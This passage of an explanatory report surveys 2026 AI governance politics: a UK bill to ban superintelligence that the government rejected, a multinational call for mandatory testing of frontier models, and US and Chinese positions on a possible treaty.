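In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers are struggling to agree on how far any rules should go.

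Other governments have asked for control of AI rather than a prohibition. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), dated 9 November, begins with a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

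The United States and China, which would have to lead the treaty, have not endorsed it. At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). China supports international rules, but its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering", as Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports. Scher and colleagues expected this reluctance and suggest reaching the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure lines of communication and moving next to negotiations on limits to training. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September resembles one of the early steps.
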